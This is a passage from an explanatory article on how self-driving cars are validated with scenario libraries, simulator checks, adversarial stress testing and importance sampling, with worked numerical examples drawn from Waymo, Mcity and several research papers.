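The denominator is how much a crash rate of *p* typically varies by chance. Suppose the faster driver crashes in 10 per cent of 400 scenarios and the slower one in 15 per cent. The typical variation is 1.5 percentage points, so the 5-point difference gives a z of 3.3. A z above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. With only 60 scenarios, the same crash rates give a z of 1.3, which isn't convincing.

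The check uses only the reference driver's results, so it doesn't favour scenarios that suit Waymo's own system. But it can't identify tests that are easy for people and hard for software. An attentive driver copes with light haze, for example, so haze tests won't separate a fast driver from a slow one, even if the haze makes the car's perception fail.

Kusano and colleagues argue that including too many easy or impossible scenarios would not affect the comparison, because the car and the reference driver would have the same outcome in each. This is true of the difference in the number of crashes, but not of the difference in crash rates. If a team adds 1,600 trivial scenarios to the 400, the rates fall from 10 and 15 per cent to 2 and 3 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1. If the team accepts any system whose crash rate is within 2 percentage points of the reference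 driver's, a system as slow as the second driver would fail the original set but pass the padded one.

### Sampling by risk

Waymo's check needs a large library and a detailed model of a human driver. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Competency Test, which an outside body could apply to any company's car without seeing inside its software. They compare it to a driving licence test. Each skill, such as avoiding a car that cuts in, has its own scenario, and the car being tested has to avoid a collision in every case the examiners choose.

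Cases in the cut-in scenario differ only in the gap between the cars when the other car starts to move across and in the difference between their speeds. The other car then keeps a constant speed and does not react. Liu and colleagues measure difficulty by the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. If we ignore response time, an automated car closing at speed *w* on a car a distance *d* ahead has to brake at a rate of at least *w*²/(2*d*).

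The examiners use this figure, along with data on how people really drive, to sort the cases into five levels. With invented boundaries, the levels might look like this:

| Gap | Closing speed | Braking needed | Level | Sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 m/s | None | Trivial | No |
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 0.6 m/s² | Low | Yes |
| 10 m | 7 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | Medium | Yes |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | High | Yes |
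| 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s² | Infeasible | No |

Passing only the hardest cases is not enough, so a hard test set should also include low-risk ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The figure shows that cars can crash in ordinary situations. It doesn't show that they handle those situations badly, because most driving is ordinary.

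The examiners then have to decide how many cases they need. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar cases too, so each pass covers a neighbourhood of untested cases around it. The riskier the case, the smaller its neighbourhood:

radius of the neighbourhood = 1 / risk

A few low-risk tests can therefore cover a large area, while high-risk tests have to be close together. If the car passes all of them, the examiners calculate how confident they can be that it has the skill:

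confidence = 1 − average chance of a hidden failure in the area covered

Passing several tests around the same case makes a hidden failure less likely. Suppose one pass leaves a 10 per cent chance that a neighbouring case would fail. If a second pass is also near that case, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, leaving aside the formula's adjustment for difficulty. If half the area has one pass nearby and half has two, the average chance of failure is 5.5 per cent, so the confidence is 94.5 per cent. The examiners keep adding tests until the confidence reaches the level they want.

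The result depends on the 10 per cent figure, which someone has to supply. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assumed that the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case was zero instead of measuring it. The formula then gives full confidence once the neighbourhoods cover the whole range, but only because of that assumption.

The formula also gives no extra weight to danger. It assigns risky cases a higher probability of failure but reduces their weight in the average by the same proportion, so the two adjustments cancel. A regulator who cared most about high-risk cases would have to calculate confidence for them separately.

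A pass-or-fail test gives the same result to a car that stops 20 centimetres from another car and one that stops 5 metres away. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure safety margins, such as the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving. They also count very wide margins as a fault, because a car that brakes much earlier or harder than others expect may be hit from behind. Examiners could also use the margins to choose further tests, since a narrow pass is a reason to test similar cases rather than assume the car would pass them.

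### When neighbouring tests disagree

Tests of four research systems show how the neighbourhood assumption can fail. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) studied InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. In these "end-to-end" systems, a neural network (a kind of machine-learning model) does most of the processing between the sensors and the controls, replacing separate programs for recognition, prediction and planning.

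Li and colleagues ran the systems in an open simulator called Carla, in four situations where a driver must choose between waiting and going. Each situation has a stationary vehicle beyond the point of conflict, and all but the traffic-light tests also have another vehicle approaching at the speed limit. They first measured how quickly each system brakes and accelerates, to work out the hardest cases in which it could still go safely. For example, if a car needs 4 seconds to clear a junction and the other vehicle approaches at 6 metres a second, the car can go only if that vehicle is at least 24 metres away. The researchers then tested distances on both sides of the limit. If the gap was too short, the car could still wait, so a crash was always a failure of the driving system.

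All four systems did badly:

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Merging onto a main road | All four crashed in some cases |
| Changing lanes | InterFuser crashed in some cases, and the other three never changed lanes |
| Crossing at a yield sign | None of the four stopped and waited safely |
| Crossing as the light turns yellow | InterFuser and MILE mostly crossed safely, Transfuser always stopped, and LMDrive failed throughout |

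The three systems that never changed lanes had no crashes in that situation, so they would get full marks on a test that counts only crashes. The researchers had to include cases in which changing lanes was clearly safe to see that these systems lacked the skill. Transfuser's perfect record at the lights is also uninformative. Its top speed is 4 metres a second, so it needs at least 5 seconds to cross the 20-metre junction. The yellow light and the pause before the cross traffic gets a green last 5 seconds in total, which leaves no time to reach the junction, so stopping was its only safe choice.

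MILE's results when merging from a standstill are the clearest evidence against the neighbourhood assumption. With a clear road beyond the junction, MILE waited safely when the other vehicle was 7.5 metres away and merged safely when it was 12.5 metres away. At 10 metres, MILE pulled out and crashed in all five runs. An examiner who tested only 7.5 and 12.5 metres would have recorded two passes and assumed that the car was safe in between. When MILE was already moving at 4 metres a second, it waited at 6.7 metres and crashed at 7.5.

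InterFuser's failures were less regular. When it merged from a standstill with the other vehicle 15 metres away, the case should have become easier as the stationary vehicle ahead was placed further away. Yet InterFuser never crashed when the stationary vehicle was at 200 metres, and crashed in one of five runs when it was at 240 metres. Li and colleagues count this as abnormal because the system failed a case after passing a harder one, but chance could also explain it. Across the 13 positions of the stationary vehicle from 40 metres upwards, InterFuser crashed in two of 65 runs, as we might see if it crashed about 3 per cent of the time at every position. If so, one pass is weak evidence about the case tested and even weaker evidence about similar cases.

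In at least one situation, each of the four systems passed a case but failed an easier one. However, none of them could drive faster than 6.5 metres a second (about 15 miles per hour), and the simulator sometimes produced different sensor data for the same scene. The assumption that a car that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones can therefore fail, but it may not fail as often in a commercial car. Anyone using the method should check the assumption on the car in question by running extra cases between those the car has passed and repeating some of them.

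The hard cases also did not reveal a basic fault. InterFuser and MILE did well when the light turned yellow as they approached, so they seemed to handle traffic lights correctly. But when the researchers tested them with a light that was already red, both drove through it.

Li and colleagues compared these results with the Carla Leaderboard, which sends each system along routes through simulated towns that mix ordinary driving with staged hazards. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for crashes and traffic violations. On four sets of routes, InterFuser came first with scores between 55.8 and 79.5 out of 100, and Transfuser came second with 49.1 to 76.1. The Leaderboard exposed the red-light violations, but its routes produced no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive. Other simulated vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in ordinary situations,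 but the system under test lost points for those too. Transfuser came second even though it caused the most crashes in ordinary driving, including 15 on one set of routes while following other traffic.

### Staged, altered and synthetic tests

The chosen timing is useful only if the engineers can reproduce it. Waymo's most common method is to stage the event on a closed track and record it with a car's sensors. Before the real run, the staff practise with only one participant moving at a time. They mark the last point at which each driver can brake and a line that nobody else may cross. They use a mannequin where a person would be in danger.

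These precautions make the staged event safer than the one the engineers want to test, so the engineers often alter the recording afterwards. If a driver on the track crosses with three seconds of warning, the engineers can move that driver's car in the simulation so that only 1.6 seconds remain. The scene still contains real sensor noise, which can delay detection. At 30 miles per hour, a system that detects the car a quarter of a second late loses more than 3 metres of braking distance. Recordings from public roads can be altered in the same way.

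Some tests, such as those at high speed, are too dangerous for a track, and others need things the track doesn't have, such as a light-rail train. Waymo builds these synthetic tests entirely in the simulator, where a model imitates the range, field of view and noise of the real sensors. Kusano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that better sensor models had let them increase the share of synthetic tests. They also warned that anyone who relies heavily on them should first show that the simulated sensors are realistic.

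### Checking the simulator

Waymo runs all the tests in simulation, including those that began on a track, so the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. One possible error is in the timing of the software. On the road, each part of the system takes time to compute, but a simulator can wait for every calculation to finish. For each part, Waymo adds a delay longer than 95 per cent of those measured on the road, which should make the simulated car respond a little late rather than early.

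To check the simulator more directly, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software each time it prepares to start driverless service in a new area. A test driver sits at the wheel, but the car stays in automated mode even if it is about to hit something. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. A car that is further ahead has braked less, so both conditions favour a simulator that makes the car look slightly worse than it is.

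This is a sensible safeguard, because a dangerous car is unlikely to pass in a pessimistic simulator. But for safety, Waymo uses only soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so the repeated tests provide no direct evidence about another car running a red light. The simulator can also meet the first condition if it wrongly adds five collisions in some scenarios and misses five in others, because the totals are still equal. The second condition needs to hold only in most runs, so the real car could do worse than the simulated one in up to 34 of 70. Kusano and colleagues don't give the collision counts, which would show how closely the simulator and track results agree.

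Waymo also checks whether its results are repeatable, because the parts of the software don't always exchange messages in the same order and two runs of the same test can differ slightly. When Waymo repeated the evaluation, a safety group's serious-injury score varied by up to about 0.6 per cent of the group's scenarios, less than its collision score did. A team should ignore any difference between two software versions that is smaller than the variation in the score it is comparing. Repeatability can't replace the track tests, because a simulator can produce the same wrong result every time.

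Waymo used this simulator for the 2022 evaluation in which its system met the NIEON criterion. Kusano and colleagues report this result without the scores for the 35 safety groups, which average about 370 scenarios each, so outsiders can't tell which groups the system passed easily and which it barely passed. Waymo has also since replaced the software it tested.

In February 2026, Waymo adopted a world model, a machine-learning model that generates scenes instead of assembling them from parts that engineers have built. The model is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera images and laser-scanner data. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the scene or describe the conditions in words. They have used it to simulate tornadoes, an elephant in the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

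Waymo does not appear to have published a comparison between the model's scenes and matching tests on a track. A scene can look right to a person and still differ from real sensor data in ways that affect the driving software. For instance, when the model works from dashcam video, it has to generate the laser data, because a dashcam has no laser scanner. Engineers could check that data on drives that recorded both video and laser data, by giving the model only the video and comparing its output with the real laser recording. They could then run the driving software on both versions and see whether it detects the same objects at the same moments and brakes at the same time.

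That check would work for a red-light runner or a pedestrian behind a van, because Waymo has real recordings of such events. It would be much harder for an elephant. If the simulated car stops for one, the test shows that the software can handle the model's simulated elephant, but engineers have little real data to check whether it is realistic.

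## Searching for failures and estimating crash rates from hard tests

In the tests described so far, engineers decide what the other road users do. They can also leave that to a search program, which runs a simulation, measures how close the car came to a crash, changes the other road users' behaviour and runs it again. A search that runs more tests where the car came close to crashing could find failures that lie between two tests the car passed, such as the one in MILE's merging tests.

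A search can also try sequences of actions that nobody would write down. Suppose another driver makes a choice every half second for ten seconds, with five options each time. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. Engineers can't list them all, but a program that learns from each run may need to try only a tiny fraction to find a failure.

### Three things to search for

Stanford AI Lab describes the usual arrangement. The driving system is a black box, meaning that the search doesn't use its inner workings. A second program, called the adversary, controls disturbances such as other people's movements, the weather and errors in the sensor readings. Engineers may also supply a model of how probable each sequence of disturbances is on the road. The adversary can then have one of three tasks:

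| Task | Question about the pedestrian behind the van | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | Is there any way of stepping out that leads to a crash? | Find faults to repair |
| Find the most likely failure | Which of the crashes is most probable on the road? | Decide what to repair first |
| Estimate the probability of failure | How often will pedestrians who step out be hit? | Judge the risk |

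Engineers can search for any failure, which is called falsification, without knowing how often events occur. To find the most likely failure, they need to know which events are more probable than others. To estimate the probability of failure, they need the actual probabilities and have to account for every kind of failure.

The most likely failure can be a very small part of the total risk. Suppose it has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other sequences of events also end in a crash, each with a probability of one in 10 million, for a combined probability of one in 1,000. Repairing only the most likely failure would remove about a thousandth of the risk.

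When a search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the program may have looked in the wrong places. How sure anyone can be of a system's safety after such a search is an open problem, according to Stanford AI Lab.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Researchers applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems in 2015 and to self-driving cars in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. For the pedestrian behind the van, a search of this kind would work roughly as follows:

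1. Engineers set up the street, the van and the approaching car. They also supply the probabilities of different walking speeds, pauses and sensor errors.
2. At each time step, the adversary chooses what the pedestrian does next and how large the sensor error is.
3. The simulator moves everything forward, and the car's software responds.
4. The adversary loses points for each improbable choice. If the run ends in a crash, it gets a bonus. Otherwise it loses more points the further the car was from hitting the pedestrian, a distance known as the miss distance.
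5. The program repeats the run many times and increasingly makes the choices that have led to high scores.

The score usually includes the logarithm of each choice's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities:

score = sum of log(probability of each choice) + crash bonus, or − penalty × miss distance if there is no crash

Suppose the adversary finds two ways to cause a crash. In one, the pedestrian sprints out at a speed that only one in 10,000 pedestrians would reach. In the other, she walks a little fast and pauses briefly, and the car slightly misjudges her distance. If these three deviations are independent and each has a probability of one in ten, together they have a probability of one in 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, the penalty is 4 points for the sprint and 3 for the combination, so the combination ranks higher in the search. An expert might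 well think of the sprint, but few would think of three small deviations that are dangerous only together.

The score includes the miss distance because nearly all early runs end without a crash, and if they all scored the same, the adversary would have nothing to learn from. But if the car reliably stops 20 centimetres from the pedestrian, scoring by miss distance may keep the search on variations of that case and away from a different kind of failure. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting several searches from different situations.

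The adversary needs very little information. In the aircraft tests, it had no access to the simulation's state and controlled events only by choosing the starting number for the simulator's random choices. A regulator could therefore search for failures in a company's system without seeing the software.

### An early demonstration and its limits

A good driving system rarely fails, so there are few failures to guide a search for more. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by using records from earlier in the same system's training, when it failed more often. They trained a second model on those records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they repeatedly drew many starting conditions at random and ran the system only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

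They tried this at DeepMind on a simulated racing car and a simulated human figure that had to stay upright. The first two rows of the table give medians for five versions of each system:

| Tests needed | Racing car | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, testing at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictions | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, testing at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
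| To estimate the failure rate, using the predictions | 750 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Using the predictions cut the number of tests needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 for the car and 3,100 for the human figure, but cut the number needed for an estimate by factors of only 14 and 34. Estimation gained less because it has to sample all the kinds of failure that matter, whereas a search can stop at the first one. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in tests. Finding a failure of the car took 2.7 hours with random testing and 1.1 minutes with the predictions, plus five minutes to train the second model.

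Random testing was also a poor way to choose between versions. Of 50 versions of the human figure's software, 36 never failed in random tests, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The predictions helped to identify a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random tests.

The racing simulator had no traffic. The researchers varied the shape of the track and defined a failure as a collision with a wall. The method also assumes that a system fails in much the same way as its earlier versions. If a new version has a new kind of fault, testers who follow the predictions will concentrate on other situations.

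Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning every situation in which the system had failed during training. This often worked better than random testing. But for one version of the human figure, the system had learned to handle those particular situations, so the reruns found none of its remaining failures. A company's regression tests can likewise miss remaining failures once its driving system has learned to handle the situations they cover.

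### Crashes that prove nothing

Researchers have since built adversaries that control surrounding traffic. If an adversary is rewarded for any crash, the easiest solution is often to steer another vehicle straight into the automated car. Such a crash may be implausible, because hardly anyone drives like that, and it may also be unavoidable, in which case it reveals no fault in the car. Penalising improbable actions helps with implausible crashes if the probabilities are right, but a plausible crash can still be unavoidable. Engineers need a reference driver to recognise unavoidable crashes.

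In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary, CARS, to cause crashes that a reference driver would have avoided in the same encounter. The reference driver is the "careful and competent driver" defined in a United Nations regulation. They hold the automated car responsible for these crashes, but this differs from legal blame, since the other driver may have started the conflict.

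At every step, CARS reassesses which surrounding vehicle poses a threat, because the first one may drop behind or turn away. It switched to another vehicle in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. On recorded urban scenes, 88.7 per cent of the crashes it caused counted as failures of the self-driving car, about twice the share for the best earlier generator in the comparison.

A high share of avoidable crashes is partly to be expected, because the researchers trained CARS to cause them. The share also depends on the reference driver. A Japanese model of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7 per cent of the crashes, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have avoided 97.1 per cent. All three models would have avoided 73.8 per cent, and these crashes are the safest choice for engineers to investigate first. None of the models would have avoided another 2.2 per cent.

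The share fell to 76.4 per cent on Chinese highways and 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues link the roundabout figure to their reference driver, which responds by braking in its lane. Braking may not be enough at a roundabout, where vehicles often approach from the side. Steering or entering more slowly might prevent some of the remaining crashes, so a team that discarded them all could miss real faults.

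A crash can be avoidable and still develop in an unrealistic way. In real crashes, people usually notice the danger and brake or swerve, but too late or too weakly. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, labelled 403 actions by road users in crash videos and judged that 234 (58 per cent) made the situation less dangerous. They used these videos to make adversaries more realistic, but measured the benefit for training driving systems, not for testing them.

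In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reconstructed crashes to generate tests. They found that vehicles controlled by two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, while real drivers increasingly braked. Their program, CrashSim, starts with an ordinary recorded scene. A model that interprets images and text picks out a vehicle that could become dangerous, taking into account how common each type of crash is. The program then finds a similar real crash and adapts that crash's movements and timing to the scene.

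Emergency reactions such as hard braking took up 32 per cent of the sequence in real crashes, compared with 22 per cent in CrashSim's crashes and 12 per cent when CrashSim ran without the real examples. The examples closed half the gap. The mix of crash types was closer to reality. About 9 per cent of CrashSim's crashes would have to move to a different broad category to match the real mix, compared with 28 per cent without the model that interprets the scene. Lane-change crashes were still too common, because the original recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

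Peng and colleagues then tested five planners, the programs that choose a car's path. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst planners were 0.08 apart on ordinary scenes and 0.58 apart on the generated crashes and near misses. The generated set separates the planners better, but it may not rank them in the order they would rank on real roads, since its examples all come from human crashes.

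### Turning hard-test results into a crash rate

The share of tests that end in a crash is not a crash rate, even if every generated crash is plausible and avoidable, because the adversary makes danger far more common than it is on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* on the road, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The true crash rate is:

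crash rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*), summed over all situations

Now suppose the tests include situation *x* with a different probability, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

crash rate = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*)

This is the average, over situations drawn with the test probabilities, of the outcome multiplied by *p*/*q*. After *n* tests, the estimate is therefore:

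estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × sum of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*) over the *n* tests

A situation that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on the road gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose, for example, that a red-light runner crosses the car's path once in 100,000 junction crossings. A team runs 2,000 simulated crossings and includes a red-light runner in half of them. The car crashes in 20 of those 1,000 encounters and in none of the ordinary crossings:

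| Crossing | Share on the road (*p*) | Share of tests (*q*) | Weight (*p*/*q*) | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a red-light runner | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Ordinary | 0.99999 | 0.5 | About 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.0004 by 2,000 gives 0.0000002, or 2 crashes per 10 million crossings. At that rate, a car would need about 100 million ordinary crossings to have 20 such crashes, so the 2,000 tests give about the same statistical precision as that much driving. With 20 crashes, the 95 per cent range is about 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per 10 million crossings, if the exposure is exactly right.

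The team still needs ordinary driving to measure the exposure, but much less of it. It would see about 20 red-light runners in 2 million crossings, a fiftieth of the driving needed to see 20 crashes. It could also count red-light runners with cameras at junctions before the car is fit to drive there, and reuse the count for the next software version.

Testing only the most dangerous situations is not the most efficient way to estimate the crash rate. Uesato and colleagues show that, when the outcome of each test is partly random, the most efficient method is to choose each situation with a probability proportional to its natural probability multiplied by the square root of its chance of failure. If two situations are equally common and the car crashes in 1 per cent of tests of one and 4 per cent of tests of the other, the team should test the second twice as often.

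### What breaks the estimate

An error in the exposure causes a proportional error in the estimated crash rate. If red-light runners actually appear three times in 100,000 crossings, the car will have 6 such crashes per 10 million crossings instead of the estimated 2. Running a million more simulations would narrow the statistical margin of error but would not correct the exposure.

The staged encounters must also resemble real ones, or be weighted to correct for the difference. Suppose half of the 1,000 red-light tests give the car less than two seconds of warning, and all 20 crashes occur in that half. The car then crashes in 4 per cent of the short-warning tests. If only a tenth of real encounters with red-light runners give so little warning, the car would crash in 0.4 per cent of real encounters. The estimate should then be 0.4 crashes per 10 million crossings, a fifth of the original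 figure.

The formula is accurate only if the tests can produce every situation in which the car might crash on the road. If the simulator has no pedestrians pushing bicycles, for example, they add nothing to the estimated crash rate, however often the car would hit them. Neither importance sampling nor the margin of error can reveal that such a situation is missing.

In the example, the 1,000 ordinary crossings are also far too few to estimate the rate of other crashes. A single crash among them would have had a weight of about 2 and would have added one crash per 1,000 crossings, which is 5,000 times the estimate of 2 per 10 million. By the rule of three, 1,000 crossings without a crash rule out only rates above about 3 per 1,000. The estimate therefore covers only crashes with red-light runners. To estimate the rate of other crashes at junctions, the team needs either a large representative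 sample or a separate set of hard tests for each danger.

### Changing only the critical moments

Importance sampling is harder to use on a whole drive than on a single encounter. A drive contains many choices by many road users, and its weight is the product of the weights of all those choices. Suppose a test alters 100 choices and each has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.25. The drive's weight could be anything from 0.8¹⁰⁰, about two ten-billionths, to 1.25¹⁰⁰, about 5 billion, so a few drives could determine the entire estimate.

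Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by leaving nearly all the traffic alone. They first built a simulated highway in which every vehicle chose its actions with the frequencies seen in recorded driving. Once a second, each vehicle could change lane to the left or right or pick one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. The researchers then looked for moments when one vehicle's choice could matter, using a measure called criticality:

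criticality = natural probability of the action × chance that it leads to a crash with the automated car

With invented numbers, one such moment might look like this:

| Other driver | Action | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next lane | Cuts in | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0002 |
| In front | Brakes hard | 0.5% | 1% | 0.00005 |
| Behind | Slows down | 5% | 0% | 0 |

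The program changes only the behaviour of the driver with the highest total, here the one in the next lane. It might take half of that driver's choices from normal behaviour and half from the dangerous actions, which would raise the chance of cutting in from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the driver cuts in, the run gets a weight of about 0.002, and if not, about 2. Everybody else drives normally, so their choices have a weight of 1.

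In 400-metre tests of two simulated driving systems, the program altered fewer than 2 per cent of the actions of nearby vehicles. To estimate the first system's crash rate to within 30 per cent, it needed about 87,000 tests, compared with 44 million in natural traffic, which made it about 500 times faster. For the second system, it needed about 23,000 tests instead of 141 million, which made it about 6,000 times faster. The weighted rates for different types of crash also matched those in natural traffic, within the same margin.

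The match is good evidence that the weighting works, but not that the rates would hold on a real highway, because the natural traffic was also simulated. Simulated speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings, which is a useful check on everyday driving but barely tests the simulation's accuracy in the final second before a crash.

The program also has to estimate the chance of a crash before it has tested the car, so Feng and colleagues calculated it with a stand-in driving model. If the stand-in easily handles an action that the real car handles badly, the program will not test that action more often, and it will appear only at its natural, very low frequency. The estimated crash rate would still be right over enough runs, because the program continues to include some normal behaviour, but over a limited number of runs it will probably be too low.

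*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-built rule with a neural network that learned when each vehicle should do something dangerous. Such a network normally struggles to learn because few events in traffic affect whether there is a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from its training. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, says this meant cutting the long stretches in which people behave as expected and keeping moments such as a driver running a red light. In one comparison, the method discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

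With this environment, the team needed about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The simulated car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests in the dangerous traffic but only about 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic, so the unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times too high.

One way of training the adversarial network made it cause more crashes but led to crash rate estimates that were too low. A network can become very good at producing one kind of crash and miss others that contribute to the true rate. The number of crashes a network finds is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to estimate the crash rate.

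### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues' assessment, published in full in October 2026, extends this approach to city streets. It combines the Behavioral Competency Test, which has fixed scenarios and levels of risk, with a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates the car's crash rate by sending it through continuous simulated traffic. Their preprint of May 2025 already included a version of the Driving Intelligence Test.

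The simulated traffic needs human drivers who make mistakes at a realistic rate. Liu and colleagues start from research that attributes 41 per cent of crashes to errors in recognising a danger, 33 per cent to bad decisions, 11 per cent to poor execution and 7 per cent to sleep. Their simulation represents human error more simply, by giving every driver a small chance at each time step of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Depending on the situation, this can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a red-light violation, a badly judged left turn or a conflict at a roundabout.

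They then adjust the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes match real statistics. Each error contributes to one or more types of crash, and the method assumes that doubling the chance of an error doubles the crashes it causes. If *a* is the number of crashes of one type that an error causes at first, and *I* is the factor by which the team changes that error's probability, then:

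simulated crashes of one type = Σ *a* × *I*, summed over the errors

Suppose that over some distance in simulation, ignoring the vehicle ahead causes 3 rear-end crashes and 1 side-on crash, and ignoring a vehicle to the side causes 2 side-on crashes, for a total of 3 crashes of each type. If the real figures are 3.6 rear-end and 2.6 side-on crashes, the team can match them by raising the frequency of the first error by 20 per cent and lowering that of the second by 30 per cent. This gives 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 rear-end crashes and 1 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.6 side-on crashes.

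With many crash types, there may be no exact solution, so the program minimises the total difference. Doubling an error's probability doesn't always exactly double the crashes it causes, so the program can at most halve or double each probability in one round. It then reruns the traffic and adjusts the probabilities again.

Liu and colleagues report 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers on a virtual version of Mcity's streets, which has six signalised junctions and three roundabouts. The real figure, from Michigan crash data, was 3.00. The simulation also closely reproduced the mix of crash types in Ann Arbor.

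This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics. A stronger check would be to calibrate the simulation on one city and see whether it predicts the crashes in another. The simulation can also match the total number of crashes while misrepresenting how they happen. If simulated drivers run red lights as often as real ones but give an approaching car an extra second of warning, the test will underestimate how often an automated car hits them. And if the official records omit some crashes, the simulated drivers will make too few mistakes.

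Once the traffic is ready, the test identifies the most critical vehicle at each moment and makes its dangerous actions more likely, much as in the earlier highway tests. A full run of about 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing on several machines. Because the traffic reacts to the car and differs on every lap, a developer can't prepare for a fixed list of cases, and the test can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

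An outside body would need more detail to repeat the calculation. Liu and colleagues describe the altered probabilities as a mixture of normal and dangerous behaviour, but their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000. Its values can't be probabilities, because they would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. This is presumably a mistake in the presentation, but every weight depends on the exact probabilities, so a tester could not calculate the weights from the printed formula.

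The published method also controls only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists, so the estimated rate wouldn't include crashes with a person who steps out from behind a van or a cyclist who swerves around an open door. In their trial, Liu and colleagues bypassed the car's perception and gave the driving software the true position of every object. They acknowledge this gap between simulation and reality and suggest adding simulated sensors. Without them, a car that fails to see other vehicles in light haze could get the same estimated crash rate as one that sees them perfectly.

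## How a hard test set misleads

A good result can be wrong because the test left something out, such as the car's perception, but it can also be wrong even when the simulator is accurate and every test is realistic. Some errors understate the car's safety, as when an adversary causes crashes that nobody could avoid. Errors that overstate it are more dangerous, and most of them come from how engineers choose the cases, reuse them and decide what counts as a pass.

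### Too many releases, too few cases

In the earlier example of twenty versions, the best score was partly luck. A larger test set reduces the luck but doesn't remove it. If the team scores 20 releases with a true pass rate of 90 per cent independently on 200 cases instead of 100, a score typically lands about 2.1 percentage points above or below 90:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 times that distance above the true rate, so the winner will score about 94 per cent. That score suggests one failure in 17 cases, but the winner will fail one new case in ten. With 2,000 cases, the best score would be only about 91 per cent.

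In practice, the releases share most of their code and run on the same cases, so they tend to pass and fail together, and luck separates their scores less than this. But a fixed set causes a worse problem, because engineers study the failures and repair them. Suppose a release fails 20 of the 200 cases and the engineers repair each failure separately, raising the score to 100 per cent. If each repair works only for the case that prompted it, the release still fails one new case in ten. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

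The usual remedy is to hide some of the cases. A team could split 400 cases at random, let the engineers study 200 of them, and have an outside body run the other 200 and report only the score. If a release scores 99 per cent on the open cases and 91 per cent on the hidden ones, luck is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, because the margin of error on the hidden score is about 4 points.

Hidden cases also become less useful as a team uses them. Each time the team uses the hidden score to choose a release, it selects partly for luck, and a case is no longer hidden once the engineers know why the car failed it. The team therefore has to move the cases that the engineers have seen into the regression tests and replace them with new hidden cases of the same kinds.

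The new cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the team should run an earlier release and the reference driver on both batches. If the earlier release scores 90 per cent on the old batch and 84 on the new one, a score of 86 for the latest release on the new batch may be an improvement. Hiding test cases from engineers can also delay an urgent repair. When a hidden case exposes a failure that engineers ought to fix at once, it is better to reveal the case and replace it than to protect the score.

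### The school buses in Austin

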